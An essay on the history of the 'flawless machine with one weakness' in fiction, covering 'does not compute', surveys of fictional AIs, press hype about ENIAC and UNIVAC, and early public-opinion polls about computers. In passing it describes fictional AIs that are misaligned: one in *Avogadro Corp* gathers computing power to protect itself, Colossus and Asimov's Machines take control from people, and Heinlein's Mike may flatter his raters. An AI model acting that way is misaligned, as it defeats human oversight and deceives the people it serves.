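"Does not compute", the catchphrase for a machine that has met something it can't process, probably comes from a situation comedy. When a member of an American Dialect Society mailing list suggested that it must come from *Star Trek* or an old film, Jesse Sheidlower of the *Oxford English Dictionary* corrected him in *Does not compute* (Sheidlower, 2001). He cited the *Random House Historical Dictionary of American Slang*, which traces the phrase to the CBS series *My Living Doll* in 1964, two years before *Star Trek* began.

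In *My Living Doll*, Julie Newmar played Rhoda, a robot in the shape of a beautiful woman, and Bob Cummings played the psychiatrist who looked after her. According to TV Obscurities, a website about forgotten television, Rhoda said "That does not compute" when she didn't understand something and "That does compute" when she did. "That does not compute" marked gaps in what she knew about people and had nothing to do with blowing up. She could type at over 200 words a minute and work out where dice would fall, but she once walked out of a shop with expensive jewellery because she didn't understand money.

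The series lasted one season, and *Lost in Space* eventually took over its Wednesday slot. The robot in that show used the phrase so often that TV Guide's *Meet Lost in Space's Robot!* credits his voice actor, Dick Tufeld, with creating it. The robot didn't explode either, but refused to go on until somebody gave him a more sensible order. Landau (2002) records in *Slang Word-Coiners* that someone on the same mailing list later guessed, without offering evidence, that the phrase dated from the 1940s. The 1964 date could still be too late, since a dictionary can only give the earliest use its editors have found.

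Real computers of the period had a similar problem. A program that divided a number by zero could crash, because no number is the right answer. Engineers later introduced a special value called "not a number", so the computer can record that a calculation has no valid result and continue.

### Could a paradox stop a real computer?

"This sentence is false" is a better paradox than Harmon's. If it is true, then it is false, as it says. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. A programmer could ask a computer to settle the question like this:

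```
set answer to TRUE
repeat:
    if answer is TRUE, set new answer to FALSE
    if answer is FALSE, set new answer to TRUE
    if new answer is the same as answer, print it and stop
    otherwise, set answer to new answer
```

The program starts by assuming that the sentence is true and calculates that it must be false. Because the two answers differ, it repeats the calculation starting from false and gets true. The third pass starts from true again, so the answers never match and the program never stops.

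The loop doesn't harm the computer, because each pass takes no more work than the last. A modern operating system also gives every program short turns on the processor, so the user could keep writing letters while the loop ran. In 1951 a computer normally ran one program at a time, and a loop like this would have tied up the whole machine until the operator stopped it, a real nuisance that Dickson exaggerated.

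The fix is to replace "repeat" with "repeat up to 1,000 times" and add a last line that prints "no answer found". The program then stops almost at once. Engineers use the same idea in equipment that has to keep running, such as a heating controller, by adding a timer that restarts the device if its program gets stuck. The Brain needed a similar safeguard, along with some banks that no question could take over.

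With a limit, the program may stop before answering a question that it would have settled on the 1,001st pass. It would be better to know in advance which programs will finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out correctly in every case. If someone had a perfect predictor, a programmer could write a program that uses the predictor on itself and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The predictor would be wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist. Paradoxes like this limit what computers can do, but they don't make computers smoke or explode.

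A paradox doesn't trap a language model in a loop. When a user asks whether "this sentence is false" is true, the model usually writes that this is the liar paradox and that philosophers disagree about how to solve it. It produces the reply word by word, and each word takes roughly the same amount of calculation whether the subject is a paradox or the weather. Developers also limit the length of replies. People can mislead real AI systems with specially crafted input, but a misled system usually keeps running and does the wrong thing.

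## How common the flawless machine was in fiction

People who write about flawless machines tend to pick famous ones, such as HAL, Nomad and Colossus. To test whether fiction usually showed machines this way, a researcher would have to choose stories without regard to how their machines behave. The researcher would then check whether each capable machine ever makes an ordinary mistake in its own work and, if it fails, whether it fails through one flaw that people can use against it.

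Nobody seems to have done a count to answer either question. Critics and researchers have sorted fictional machines since at least 1962, but by theme, personality, or the hopes and fears associated with them. Their samples still provide some evidence, partly through what they left out.

### Computers in stories, films and television

*Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962) discusses 28 works, from *Erewhon* to magazine stories of the time. Marcia Ascher, an assistant professor of mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, published the article in the December 1962 issue of *Computers and Automation*, an early computing magazine. She grouped the works under headings such as creativity, elections and chess, but didn't count how many belonged under each. In her judgement, more of them stressed people's responsibility for what computers do than predicted that machines would destroy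 humanity.

Some computers in fiction are as accurate as HAL is supposed to be. In "The Predicting Machine" (1959), the United Nations asks a computer to describe the world in 2200, and it answers, "One world under God." Further questions reveal that this is because the human race will be extinct. In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958), people have relied on computers for so long that they are amazed when a man works out sums with pencil and paper.

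Other computers on her list go wrong. In "Cybernetic Scheduler" (1958), a college computer causes chaos when it starts advising students on what to study. In "Alicia Marches on Washington" (1961), a woman tries to return $86.16 that the tax authorities refunded by mistake, and the computer in charge tells her, "We do not make mistakes. To err is human." Ascher thought this an unfortunate portrayal of a computer, and thought the story had probably reached more readers than anything else on the list because it ran in *The Saturday Evening Post*.

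A few stories are hard to classify. In "They've Been Working On…" (1958), somebody leaves a detail that seems minor out of the program that schedules a railway, and confusion follows. The computer followed its program exactly, so a critic could call it accurate and blame the programmer, or call it flawed because of the confusion it caused. Ascher put stories like this under "literal fulfilment", and counting their machines as flawless makes the total far higher.

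For film and television, the closest thing to a sample is Steve Anderson's online study of computers in American media from 1950 to 1980. Its *Media Chronology* page lists 29 clips, and five of the captions describe a mistake or a breakdown. In *Fail Safe* (1964), a hardware failure starts an accidental nuclear attack, and in another clip, a computer that marks educational tests mistakes Patty Duke's character for a genius. The other three are scenes of "punch card chaos" in comedies. Computers of the time stored data on stiff paper cards with holes in them, and *Punch Card Chaos*, another page of the study, identifies an explosion of cards as comedy's standard sign that a computer has failed.

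Anderson describes one of these scenes, from *That Touch of Mink* (1962). Doris Day's character, arguing with a colleague, presses buttons on a control panel without noticing, including one marked "Master Control". Cards fly out of a whole room of computers, and she resigns, shouting that she is not a robot. The machines were working until she pressed the buttons, so the scene is as much about a careless person as about a faulty computer.

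Five captions out of 29 is about 17%, but that figure is probably too low, because each caption describes only one scene. The caption for the romantic comedy *Desk Set* (1957) mentions only the arrival of the computer EMERAC. Later in the film, a payroll computer sends dismissal notices to everyone in the company, including its president. Anderson also chose his clips to illustrate different criticisms of computing, so they aren't a representative sample of what Americans watched.

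Four of the five captions come from comedies, most of them set in ordinary workplaces or schools. American audiences in the 1960s were evidently used to seeing computers fail, though perhaps less often in science fiction. A survey that leaves out comedy will therefore tend to overstate how reliable fictional computers were.

Christopher Noessel, a designer who writes about the technology in films, surveyed about 120 film and television titles for *Untold AI* (2018). He left out the robot women of *Austin Powers* because it is hard to tell which of a comic robot's traits are there only for the joke. He also excluded technology he considered mundane, such as the doors in *Star Trek*, which he notes work perfectly within the story. In a reply to a reader, he adds that he decided against including the ship's computer from the original series. He had good reasons for these choices, but they removed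 some of the most reliable machines as well as some of the most faulty.

Noessel asked what each of about 120 titles implied about real AI, and added a new lesson to his list whenever none of the existing ones fitted. An *Untold AI* (2018) post ranks the 35 resulting lessons by frequency, with "AI will be useful servants" first and "Evil will use AI for Evil" second. AI that does work humans cannot comes eighth, AI that needs help learning eleventh, and AI that interprets instructions in surprising ways twenty-sixth. None of the 35 is that AI will make ordinary mistakes. Noessel was looking for lessons about what to do, so he may have passed over mistakes that didn't matter to the plot. Even so, this is probably the best evidence from any survey that screen AI seldom makes everyday errors.

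### Academic studies

The most systematic study is *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked with seven experts from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan to collect 115 fictional AIs that first appeared between 1912 and 2019. Of these, 93 came from novels and only seven from films. Japan supplied 55 and the United States 52, so very few came from elsewhere.

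Two experts scored the AIs on nine traits, including friendliness, consciousness, language, learning and generality (how many different things an AI can do). Accuracy and reliability were not among them. A statistical method then sorted the AIs into four groups by how similar their scores were:

- 46 were like humans, such as the robots in Asimov's *I, Robot*.
- 26 were "buddies" that work alongside people, often as vehicles. HAL is in this group.
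- 25 were "infrastructure", such as Skynet in *The Terminator*.
- 18 were "machines" that are less intelligent than people.

The last group scored only 0.04 out of 1 for generality and 0.15 for learning. Osawa and colleagues say that the inflexibility of these machines often damages human society, which is a kind of failure. They also mention that some buddies run out of control because of dilemmas over human orders, which is HAL's single weakness. They give no figures for how often either happens.

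Even if the study had scored accuracy, it couldn't have settled how common flawless machines were. When several AIs had similar characteristics, the experts kept only the original. This is a sensible way to map the variety of fictional AI, but showing what was usual in fiction requires counting the copies too. If fifty writers had copied HAL, the sample would include only the original.

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and grouped the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. They paired the hope of a much longer life with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope of a life free of work with the fear of becoming redundant. They also paired the hope that AI will satisfy people's desires with the fear that people will stop needing each other, and the hope of power over others with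 the fear that AI will turn against its owners. Most of these hopes and fears require a capable machine, since an incompetent one would be unlikely to put people out of work. But a machine can take someone's job and still make mistakes, so the categories don't distinguish a flawless machine from a capable one that makes errors, such as a very good chatbot.

For *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), students at SWPS University in Warsaw studied 51 films and 22 series episodes, all from Western countries and chosen mainly for their popularity. They recorded the humanisation of machines about twice as often as any other theme. Another theme, trust and distrust, doesn't necessarily show how reliable the machines were, since a character may distrust a surveillance computer precisely because it is accurate. The students say they did not intend the sample to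 be representative.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) has a newer list, but it is even less suitable. The paper asked a language model to recall works in which a robot or AI behaves well or badly, then repeatedly asked it to add whatever was missing. It sought examples of ethical and unethical conduct, which reveal little about the machines' accuracy. The list also includes *Coded Bias* (2020), a documentary about real software.

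### Yu's scores for uneven competence

On 5 November 2026 James Yu published a ranking that does score something close to the question. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, gave each work between 0 and 5 points on fifteen features of real AI, such as learning from human feedback, use of language and the economics of selling it. One of the fifteen is uneven competence. The five highest-ranked works did very differently on it:

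| Work | Year | Uneven competence (0–5) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | 2010 | 4 | 65 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" | 2020 | 3 | 62 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* | 2015 | 4 | 61 |
| Robert A. Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | 1966 | 5 | 61 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* | 2011 | 1 | 60 |

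In *Avogadro Corp*, a program learns from a company's email which words will get the reply a sender wants, then gathers computing power to protect itself. Yu gives it the top score for its training data but 1 for uneven competence, so a writer could foresee much about language models without foreseeing how uneven their abilities would be.

One person chose the works, the features and the scores, and another reader might easily give Heinlein a 3. The ranking rewards resemblance to real AI, so its top entries are the least likely to be typical of science fiction. It shows that fiction had some uneven machines, one as early as 1966. Yu suggests they were uncommon, contrasting Heinlein's computer with "the perfectly rounded intellects of most science fiction", but doesn't count them.

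### Machines that are uneven or plainly wrong

Heinlein's computer, Mike, runs much of the Moon's infrastructure and secretly helps its colonists organise a revolution. Mike is fascinated by jokes but can't tell which ones are funny. Mannie, a computer technician, offers to mark about a hundred of the more than eleven thousand jokes in Mike's file, for example as funny once or funny always, so that Mike can work out what makes a joke funny. Another revolutionary, Wyoh, marks the same jokes, and where the two disagree, Mike tends to side with her. Yu compares this to the way developers train models on human ratings, and suggests that Mike may be telling the newest rater what she wants to hear.

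Early in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the authorities call in Mannie, a computer technician, because the computer Mike has overpaid a janitor by ten million billion dollars. Mike did it on purpose, as a joke. His poor sense of humour contradicts the idea that fictional machines were good at everything, but he is still accurate at his own job, and in that sense he is as flawless as HAL was meant to be. Fictional machines with a single weakness typically lack some human quality, and Mike fits that pattern, except that nobody uses his weakness to defeat him.

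The starship's computer in *Aurora* is similar. Devi, an engineer, asks it to turn its enormous archive of recordings into an account of the voyage, and it doesn't know which events matter. It gradually improves with her criticism and ends up narrating the novel. Its competence is clearly uneven, because it can run a starship but struggles at first to tell the story of a journey, which people find much easier. However, a story can be told badly without containing anything false.

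"Trurl's Machine", a comic story from the 1960s by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, is a better counterexample to the claim about accuracy. Trurl, an inventor who is himself a robot, builds a thinking machine eight storeys high and asks it what two plus two makes. It says seven, and gives the same answer after he adjusts it. When Trurl and his friend Klapaucius insult it, the machine breaks loose and chases them across the country, demanding that they agree with it, until falling rocks crush it.

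Lem's machine gets even the easiest question wrong, so it has no special weakness hidden under great ability. It is confident like a chatbot that hallucinates, but unlike the chatbot, it gives the same wrong answer every time, as the adding program with the missing carrying step does.

### Dull computers

In a July 2026 TechnoLlama post, Andres Guadamuz calls the "dumb AI" "probably one of the most common" kinds in science fiction. His examples are most of the ships' computers in *Star Trek* and the onboard AI in *Project Hail Mary*. He says these machines have limited abilities and can be infuriating to deal with. He considers evil AI another of the most popular kinds, and complains that its makers usually drove it mad or gave it conflicting orders, as with HAL.

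If he is right, dull computers fit only half of the generalisation. They are nearly always accurate, but most of them have no single weakness, because the plot never depends on their failure. Ascher noticed in 1962 that many stories included a computer only as part of the setting, and Noessel deliberately left such machines out. A full count would therefore probably find more machines that are accurate than the existing surveys suggest, and a smaller share that fail like HAL.

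Guadamuz also points to stories that have almost no capable machines. In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, humanity has outlawed thinking machines, and in Asimov's *Foundation*, robots have nearly disappeared. Neither story is evidence either way.

### Decades, countries and media

The generalisation that fictional machines were flawless best fits American science fiction from about the 1940s to the end of the 1960s, mainly stories where a computer causes the trouble. Even for these, "often" is safer than "usually", since stories from those years include Mike, the railway scheduler and Asimov's broken Multivac.

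Earlier machines fit the flawless type less well. The automaton in Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", from the 1890s, is an imperfect chess player that strangles its maker after losing to him. In *Computers in Fiction*, Franklin describes a story in which people live in underground cells and depend on a single machine for everything, including medical care, until it breaks down and civilisation ends. The machine must have worked well for a long time for people to become so dependent on it, but it eventually proves unreliable, and its breakdown gives nobody a way to outwit it. Franklin says that fiction about overdependence on machines was quite commonplace by the 1930s.

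Since 2010, Chiang, Robinson and Liu have written about AIs that learn slowly and unevenly. These three works were chosen by one person and are weak evidence of a trend. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* also found that recent authors were slow to write about machine learning at all.

There is much less evidence from outside the United States. Japan supplies nearly half of the AIs that Osawa and colleagues collected, but they don't compare the two countries, and they acknowledge that their results may reflect a Japanese cultural background. Lem's machine, from Poland, is far from flawless. The French film *Alphaville* (1965), by Jean-Luc Godard, is a clear example of a machine with a single weakness. Its computer, Alpha 60, runs a city where emotions and poetry are illegal, and a secret agent defeats it by giving poetic answers to its questions.

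The medium also matters. Yu's five highest-ranked works are all prose, perhaps because a novelist has room to show a machine learning something badly. Science Fiction Filmsite's *Promise of Science* (2000), a University of Michigan student site, says that when a computer is central to a science fiction film, the conflict is often about a problem with the machine. The problem doesn't always lie in the computer's own work, though. In *Gog* (1954), Russian agents alter the computer's program. In *Forbidden Planet* (1956), an alien computer has run and repaired itself for thousands of years with no sign of wear. Its builders designed it to magnify the power of their minds but forgot about their repressed instincts, which it also magnified, and their whole civilisation died.

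## Why writers made machines this way

Critics have suggested that writers gave machines perfect skill and one flaw because the plot demanded it, because they were copying the computers of their day, because they were retelling older stories about artificial beings, or because they wanted to show what people have and machines lack. Critics mostly infer these reasons from the finished stories, so a good way to test each explanation is to look for stories it doesn't fit.

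### The needs of the plot

In his TechnoLlama post, Andres Guadamuz compares AI in science fiction to magic in fantasy, which usually comes with limits. His argument, extended a little to cover hostile machines, goes like this:

1. A story holds people's interest because the characters' choices settle how it ends.
2. A machine that was better than people at everything would settle it alone.
3. A writer who wants a story therefore has to limit the machine, ban it or give it a weak point.

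If the *Enterprise*'s computer in *Star Trek* could work out every possible course of a battle with the Borg, the crew would only have to follow its instructions. A smarter computer in *Project Hail Mary* would make the human hero and his alien friend look less clever. In *Dune*, computers are outlawed, and much of the story depends on the abilities of the human specialists who replace them, such as the Mentats. In *Star Wars*, Luke Skywalker turns off his targeting computer and trusts the Force at Obi-Wan Kenobi's urging, so a person makes the decisive shot.

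Limits and bans don't suit a hostile machine, which has to be formidable for anyone to fear it. A single weakness works better, because the machine can win every scene until the last one. But the plot doesn't require the machine to be flawless otherwise. Constant mistakes would give its enemies too many ways to win, but a machine that made a few ordinary ones could still be frightening.

The main difficulty is that some good stories let the machine win. Colossus and the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" both end up in charge, and the drama comes from people discovering that they have lost control. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, AIs called Minds are far more capable than the human characters, and the series works without banning them. Guadamuz complains that the Minds' conversation is too human, though he suspects that readers couldn't relate to a truly advanced AI. His first premise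 is therefore too strong. Readers have to care what the characters choose, but those choices don't have to settle the ending. Giving the machine a weakness therefore makes the writer's job easier but isn't necessary.

The needs of plot also can't explain why the image of the flawless machine best fits American stories from the 1940s to the 1960s, because writers in 2010 had the same needs.

### The computers that writers knew

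Real computers in those decades were exact at arithmetic and followed their instructions, sensible or not. If writers invented machines by exaggerating real ones, they would get machines that make no errors in their work but can't cope with a bad instruction. This would explain both the flawlessness and the single weakness, at least when the weakness is a contradiction or a conflict of orders.

The American public saw such a computer in February 1946, when the Army unveiled ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic machine built at the University of Pennsylvania. Martin (1995) describes the demonstration in *ENIAC*. The mathematician Arthur Burks told reporters that he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button, and ENIAC finished before they had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target, a calculation that took a person three days.

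When a school student wrote to John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, about using a computer for an algebra problem, he replied that the machine could do only arithmetic and that a person had to know which steps it should carry out. Alan Turing, who was designing a computer in Britain, expected people to use it at first in a strictly disciplined way. In a letter quoted by the philosopher Jack Copeland, he warned that a machine used that way would be "entirely uncritical when anything goes wrong". The Brain in "The Monkey Wrench" fits that description, as it devotes all its circuits to one silly sentence while the heating fails.

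The dates don't always fit this explanation, though. In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941) and "Runaround" (1942), a robot breaks down because its rules conflict. ENIAC was still years away, and a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. Martin says the dictionary definition changed after 1946. Asimov can't have got the idea from electronic computers, although desk calculators were already exact and literal enough to suggest it.

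### "Giant brains" in the press

Most writers probably knew computers only from the news. Martin analysed 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about ENIAC from 1946 and 1947, mainly their headlines, and found that they repeatedly portrayed the machine as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. A Philadelphia paper announced, "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". The *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC a "mathematical Frankenstein" that outran the human brain "without a single one of many mistakes he might make".

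These articles would have given a writer nearly everything needed for a flawless machine. But Martin reprints far more headlines praising speed than accuracy, so "infallible" is probably the least well supported of her four qualities.

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, popularised the term "giant brains" in his 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. In a passage quoted in *This Day In Information* (2010), he compared computers to a brain "made of hardware and wire instead of flesh and nerves". His standard for a brain was low. According to Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins*, a machine qualified if it could handle information, move it around inside itself and control the order of its own operations. Readers could build one at home from relays, two light bulbs and a pair of homemade tape readers. In January 1957, Radio & Television News' *Behind Giant Brains*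 called the phrase "much abused".

Martin blames journalists for this image and says that scientists resisted it. The British physicist Douglas Hartree, for example, wrote to the London *Times* to object to its headline "An Electronic Brain". But IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* says that ENIAC's own engineers presented it as an autonomous, intelligent machine, which hid the work of the six women who operated it.

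Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine*, also think that Martin underrates the researchers' part. They studied *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* up to 1975, because researchers wrote for both magazines and scientists and engineers read them. They started with about 1,840 articles on computing and related subjects, chose about 200 for close reading, and identified three patterns:

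- Authors described machines in words borrowed from other fields. A 1971 report titled "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" was about a robot with a sense of touch.
- They treated present failures as problems that the future would solve. In 1964 one contributor had no doubt that a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities within twenty years.
- They kept arguing about whether a thinking machine was possible. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a machine as complex as the brain, built from vacuum tubes, would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it.

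Natale and Ballatore argue that critics helped keep the idea of a thinking machine alive, because controversy brought it attention. Their study is good evidence that researchers spread the idea, but it doesn't show that the researchers called the machines flawless. An author who promises that a fault will be gone in twenty years admits that it exists. A novelist who read these magazines would have learned about ambitious machines that still had many faults.

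The computer industry also came to regret the "electronic brain", in its case because office workers feared for their jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports on the work of Charles Yood, a doctoral student in history who found old cartoons, articles and press releases in IBM's archives. Yood says the media of the day described machines that worked "faster than a human, tirelessly, and without errors". In one cartoon, an executive gets tearful over a computer button that does the job he had when he joined the company.

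The industry responded with a publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, to persuade people that computers would not put them out of work. A 1961 government study of 20 companies found that only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a new computer had lost their jobs. Yood thinks that figure is a little misleading because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. As he describes it, the campaign was about jobs. It probably did not challenge the belief that computers were accurate, since companies that sold them had little reason to tell customers that the machines made mistakes.

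### UNIVAC on election night

On 4 November 1952 millions of Americans could watch an "electronic brain" forecast the presidential election on television. CBS had arranged for a UNIVAC computer in Philadelphia to compare early returns with past results. *Battle of the Brains* (Chinoy, 2010) reconstructs the night from recordings and archives. With a small part of the vote counted, UNIVAC forecast a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. Most people expected a close race, so the computer's operators assumed that the forecast was wrong. They held it back and revised the program, and CBS broadcast a new forecast of a narrower win. Eisenhower won by a landslide, and hours into the broadcast a member of the UNIVAC team admitted on air what they had done.

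People have retold this ever since as the night a computer outsmarted its programmers. In that version, the machine was right all along and only the humans made a mistake, which is also how HAL explains the disagreement about the antenna.

Chinoy's account is much messier. CBS viewers saw a string of blunders and a mock-up of the computer's console, whose flashing lights reportedly ran on the kind of timers used for Christmas trees. The commentator Eric Sevareid said he was delighted that "UNIVAC, our machine competitor, was wrong for awhile". On NBC, a desk-sized computer called the Monrobot had apparently given the odds of an Eisenhower win before CBS showed any forecast from UNIVAC. Reviews were mixed, but UNIVAC's makers had the better story, and their version lasted.

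Science fiction writers were evidently paying attention to this kind of news. In Asimov's "Franchise", published in 1955, the computer Multivac questions a single voter and works out the whole election result from his answers. Asimov almost certainly had UNIVAC in mind. But the broadcast can only have reinforced the idea of a flawless machine, not introduced it, because "The Evitable Conflict" had appeared two years before the broadcast.

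### Machines that learn and make mistakes

Mid-century writers could also have read about machines other than rule-based programs. Turing (1950) thought the common claim that "machines cannot make mistakes" confused two kinds of error. He distinguished errors of functioning, in which a broken part keeps a machine from doing what its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine in perfect working order produces a false statement. For example, a program that only printed "0 = 1" would be wrong every time even though nothing was broken.

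Turing's more serious example was a machine that draws general conclusions from experience. It would have to be wrong sometimes, just as English children who have met only English speakers tend to decide that everybody speaks English. He proposed starting with a simple "child" machine and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. He had already taught one a few things.

Other scientists were interested in learning too, and debated it at the Macy conferences, meetings held from 1946 to 1953 on what machines and living things have in common. According to Communications of the ACM, a citation analysis shows that research on neural networks, the approach behind today's language models, was more prominent in the 1950s than the rival approach of manipulating symbols by rules. Natale and Ballatore mention that Arthur Samuel of IBM worked from 1952 on a program that learned to play draughts.

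A well-read writer in 1955 could therefore have invented a computer that learned, guessed and was often wrong. Many writers may never have heard of this work, since Turing published his paper in a philosophy journal while newspapers were full of stories about "giant brains". Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for later writers. By 1968 Clarke knew enough about heuristics to put the word into HAL's name, but he still gave the 9000 series a perfect record. He must have had another reason for making HAL flawless, perhaps to make its first error a shock.

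### Older stories about artificial beings

Scalzi argues that films modelled artificial minds on the monsters of legend because "there was no other model to be had". Inventors had been making mechanical figures for centuries, but figures such as Hero of Alexandria's first-century puppets moved without thinking. Writers who wanted a thinking machine had to model its mind on something else, and old stories had plenty of unnatural beings with minds like ours.

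Scalzi traces several film machines to older stories. The Terminator is a golem, a clay figure in Jewish legend that comes to life and obeys its maker. The AI in *Her* is Galatea, the statue in Greek myth that comes to life for the sculptor who loves it. The machines of *The Matrix* feed off people as vampires do, and C-3PO has more in common with Frankenstein's creature than with a steam engine.

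Of these stories, the golem best explains the machines' single weakness. In one well-known version, the maker writes the Hebrew word for "truth" on the golem's forehead. Rubbing out one letter leaves the word for "dead", and the golem stops. Kirk does something rather similar when he destroys a computer by finding the right words. But these stories do little to explain why the machines are flawless. Frankenstein's creature makes terrible mistakes, Galatea does no work in which she could make any, and vampires have many weaknesses.

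A resemblance between two characters doesn't prove that one came from the other. A story about an unstoppable golem and one about an unstoppable space probe both need some way to stop the threat, so their writers could have arrived at similar endings independently.

Scalzi's claim that writers had no other model is true of *Metropolis* in 1927, but much less so after 1946. In his favour, the *Los Alamos Times* had a real computer to write about that year and still invoked Frankenstein. Asimov knew that story too, but such stories influenced his robots mainly as an example to avoid. He later explained that he had grown tired of robots that turned on their makers, so he wrote about robots with built-in safeguards. Those safeguards became the Three Laws, and conflicts between the laws gave him his plots.

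### What people have and machines lack

If a machine is bad at everything, its lack of compassion proves very little. If it does everything perfectly and still brings disaster because it has no compassion, the audience learns what compassion is worth. The argument has three steps:

1. Writers and audiences wanted to see that people have something valuable that machines don't.
2. The contrast is clearest when the machine equals or beats people at everything else.
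3. The writer therefore gives the machine perfect skill, leaves out one human quality, and lets that gap decide the story.

There is good evidence that people wanted this reassurance. According to Scalar's *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, a study of computers on screen before the microprocessor, films and television shows nearly always brought in a computer to disrupt the story or threaten the social order, and then reasserted "the primacy of human values". In the comedy *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), a scientist boasts to three senators about a naval computer's "superhuman memory" but won't say it can think.

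People wanted the same reassurance outside fiction. The War Department told reporters in 1946 that ENIAC would not replace creative human thought. Before the 1952 election, an ABC news director scorned the other networks' electronic gimmicks and promoted his commentators as "human brains", although IBM machines helped with ABC's election-night coverage.

This explanation also gives writers a reason to make the machine flawless. Turing's paper discusses a list of things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. Some of Turing's contemporaries evidently saw error as a human quality, like humour, that machines lacked. (Turing was tempted to reply, "Are they any the worse for that?") A writer who agreed with them might make a machine flawless to show that it wasn't human.

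But many fictional machines fail because they are too much like people. According to Kubrick, HAL has an emotional crisis, and the M-5 seems to give up out of guilt. In Kurt Vonnegut's "EPICAC" (1950), a computer falls in love with a woman, learns that she can't love a machine, and destroys itself. A defender could reply that these stories are still about human feeling and the harm it can do. But if machines with feelings and machines without them both support the explanation, it is hard to think of a story that would count against it. Scalar's finding has a similar problem, since almost any ending in which people win reasserts human values.

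### How the explanations fit together

Two of these explanations account for both the machines' flawlessness and their single weakness. Writers who drew on real computers imagined machines that were exact but literal, and writers who wanted a contrast with people imagined machines that were perfect but inhuman. The needs of plot and the influence of older stories mainly explain the weakness.

The computers that writers knew are probably the best explanation for the machines' flawlessness, because they also fit the dates. The plot gave writers a reason to include a way of beating the machine, and their message helped decide which one. Dickson used a contradiction because he wanted a joke about overconfidence, while the computer in Godard's *Alphaville* can't cope with poetry because Godard wanted to defend it.

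If writers copy the computers around them, fiction should change now that those computers hallucinate. Scalzi predicts that films will slowly replace the terrifying machine with one that confidently recommends salt in your coffee. Since the needs of plot would be the same as before, a wave of such films would be good evidence that real computers shaped the old ones.

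## What people expected of real machines

When the classic stories about computers appeared, few of their readers and viewers had used one. Most people knew computers from printed bills, the news and fiction. Surveys from the period suggest that many of them expected a lot from computers, but that far fewer believed in a machine like HAL.

### Surveys from the 1970s and early 1980s

In an American survey published in 1970, Robert Lee found two separate views of the computer, one as a helpful tool and the other as an autonomous thinking machine that inspired awe. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an article about a later Australian survey, calls these machines "beneficial tools of mankind" and "awesome thinking machines". The second view is closer to the machines in films, but people can be in awe of a machine without believing it is accurate.

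Canadian researchers asked people directly about the accuracy of computers. For the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), interviewers questioned 1,030 people across Canada in June 1971, three years after the film *2001* came out. The government mainly wanted to know whether people would welcome computer services at home, but the survey covered many other topics.

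| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can cause serious errors because they don't take human factors into account | 69% | 19% |
| There is almost no limit to what computers can do | 53% | 30% |
| Computers are extremely accurate and exact | 45% | 45% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% |

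In a separate question, people chose among three descriptions of the computer: 60% picked "very efficient mathematical machine", 19% picked "another appliance" and 16% picked "intelligent machine". Only 7% of the sample thought a computer was more intelligent than the average person.

Although 53% saw almost no limit to what computers could do, only 16% called them intelligent. These views are compatible, because a tool can have endless uses without having a mind, as electricity does. The question may also have lowered the 16% figure, since people who thought computers were both efficient and intelligent had to leave one out. This effect was probably small, because only 14% agreed that computers could think as humans do, and that question didn't force a choice.

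The even split on accuracy surprised the researchers, since 64% of the sample had never had trouble with computer errors on bills and other printouts sent to their homes. Another 29% had, and 7% weren't sure. Since 45% doubted that computers were accurate, at least 9% of the sample must have had doubts without having had such trouble themselves. Perhaps they had heard about other people's absurd bills, or had seen comedies in which punch cards fly across the room.

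The most popular belief in the table is also the closest to the fictional pattern. Seven people in ten thought that computers could go badly wrong because they lacked something human, which is the only weakness of many machines in *Star Trek*. People could also have reached this belief through everyday experience, such as trying to get a computer to correct a gas bill.

The researchers then looked for sets of questions that the same people tended to answer alike. One set, which they named "Supermachine", linked the beliefs that computers are extremely accurate, have almost no limits, think as humans do, and make better decisions than people. Anyone who held all four would believe in something very like the flawless machine. But the link was weak, accounting for 4.5% of the variation in the answers, and the researchers couldn't work out what kind of person held these beliefs.

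The researchers had also run small discussion groups and interviews before the survey. In Montreal, some people called the computer "la savante" (the learned one) or a "machine idéale" and expected unbiased information from it. The researchers thought the machine's impersonal image let people forget the bias of the programmer, whom they never saw. The Social Survey Research Centre warned that these groups were too small to give more than a rough idea of opinion.

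Most respondents to a national survey in the United States thought that computers were making life better but also had serious worries, according to *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972).

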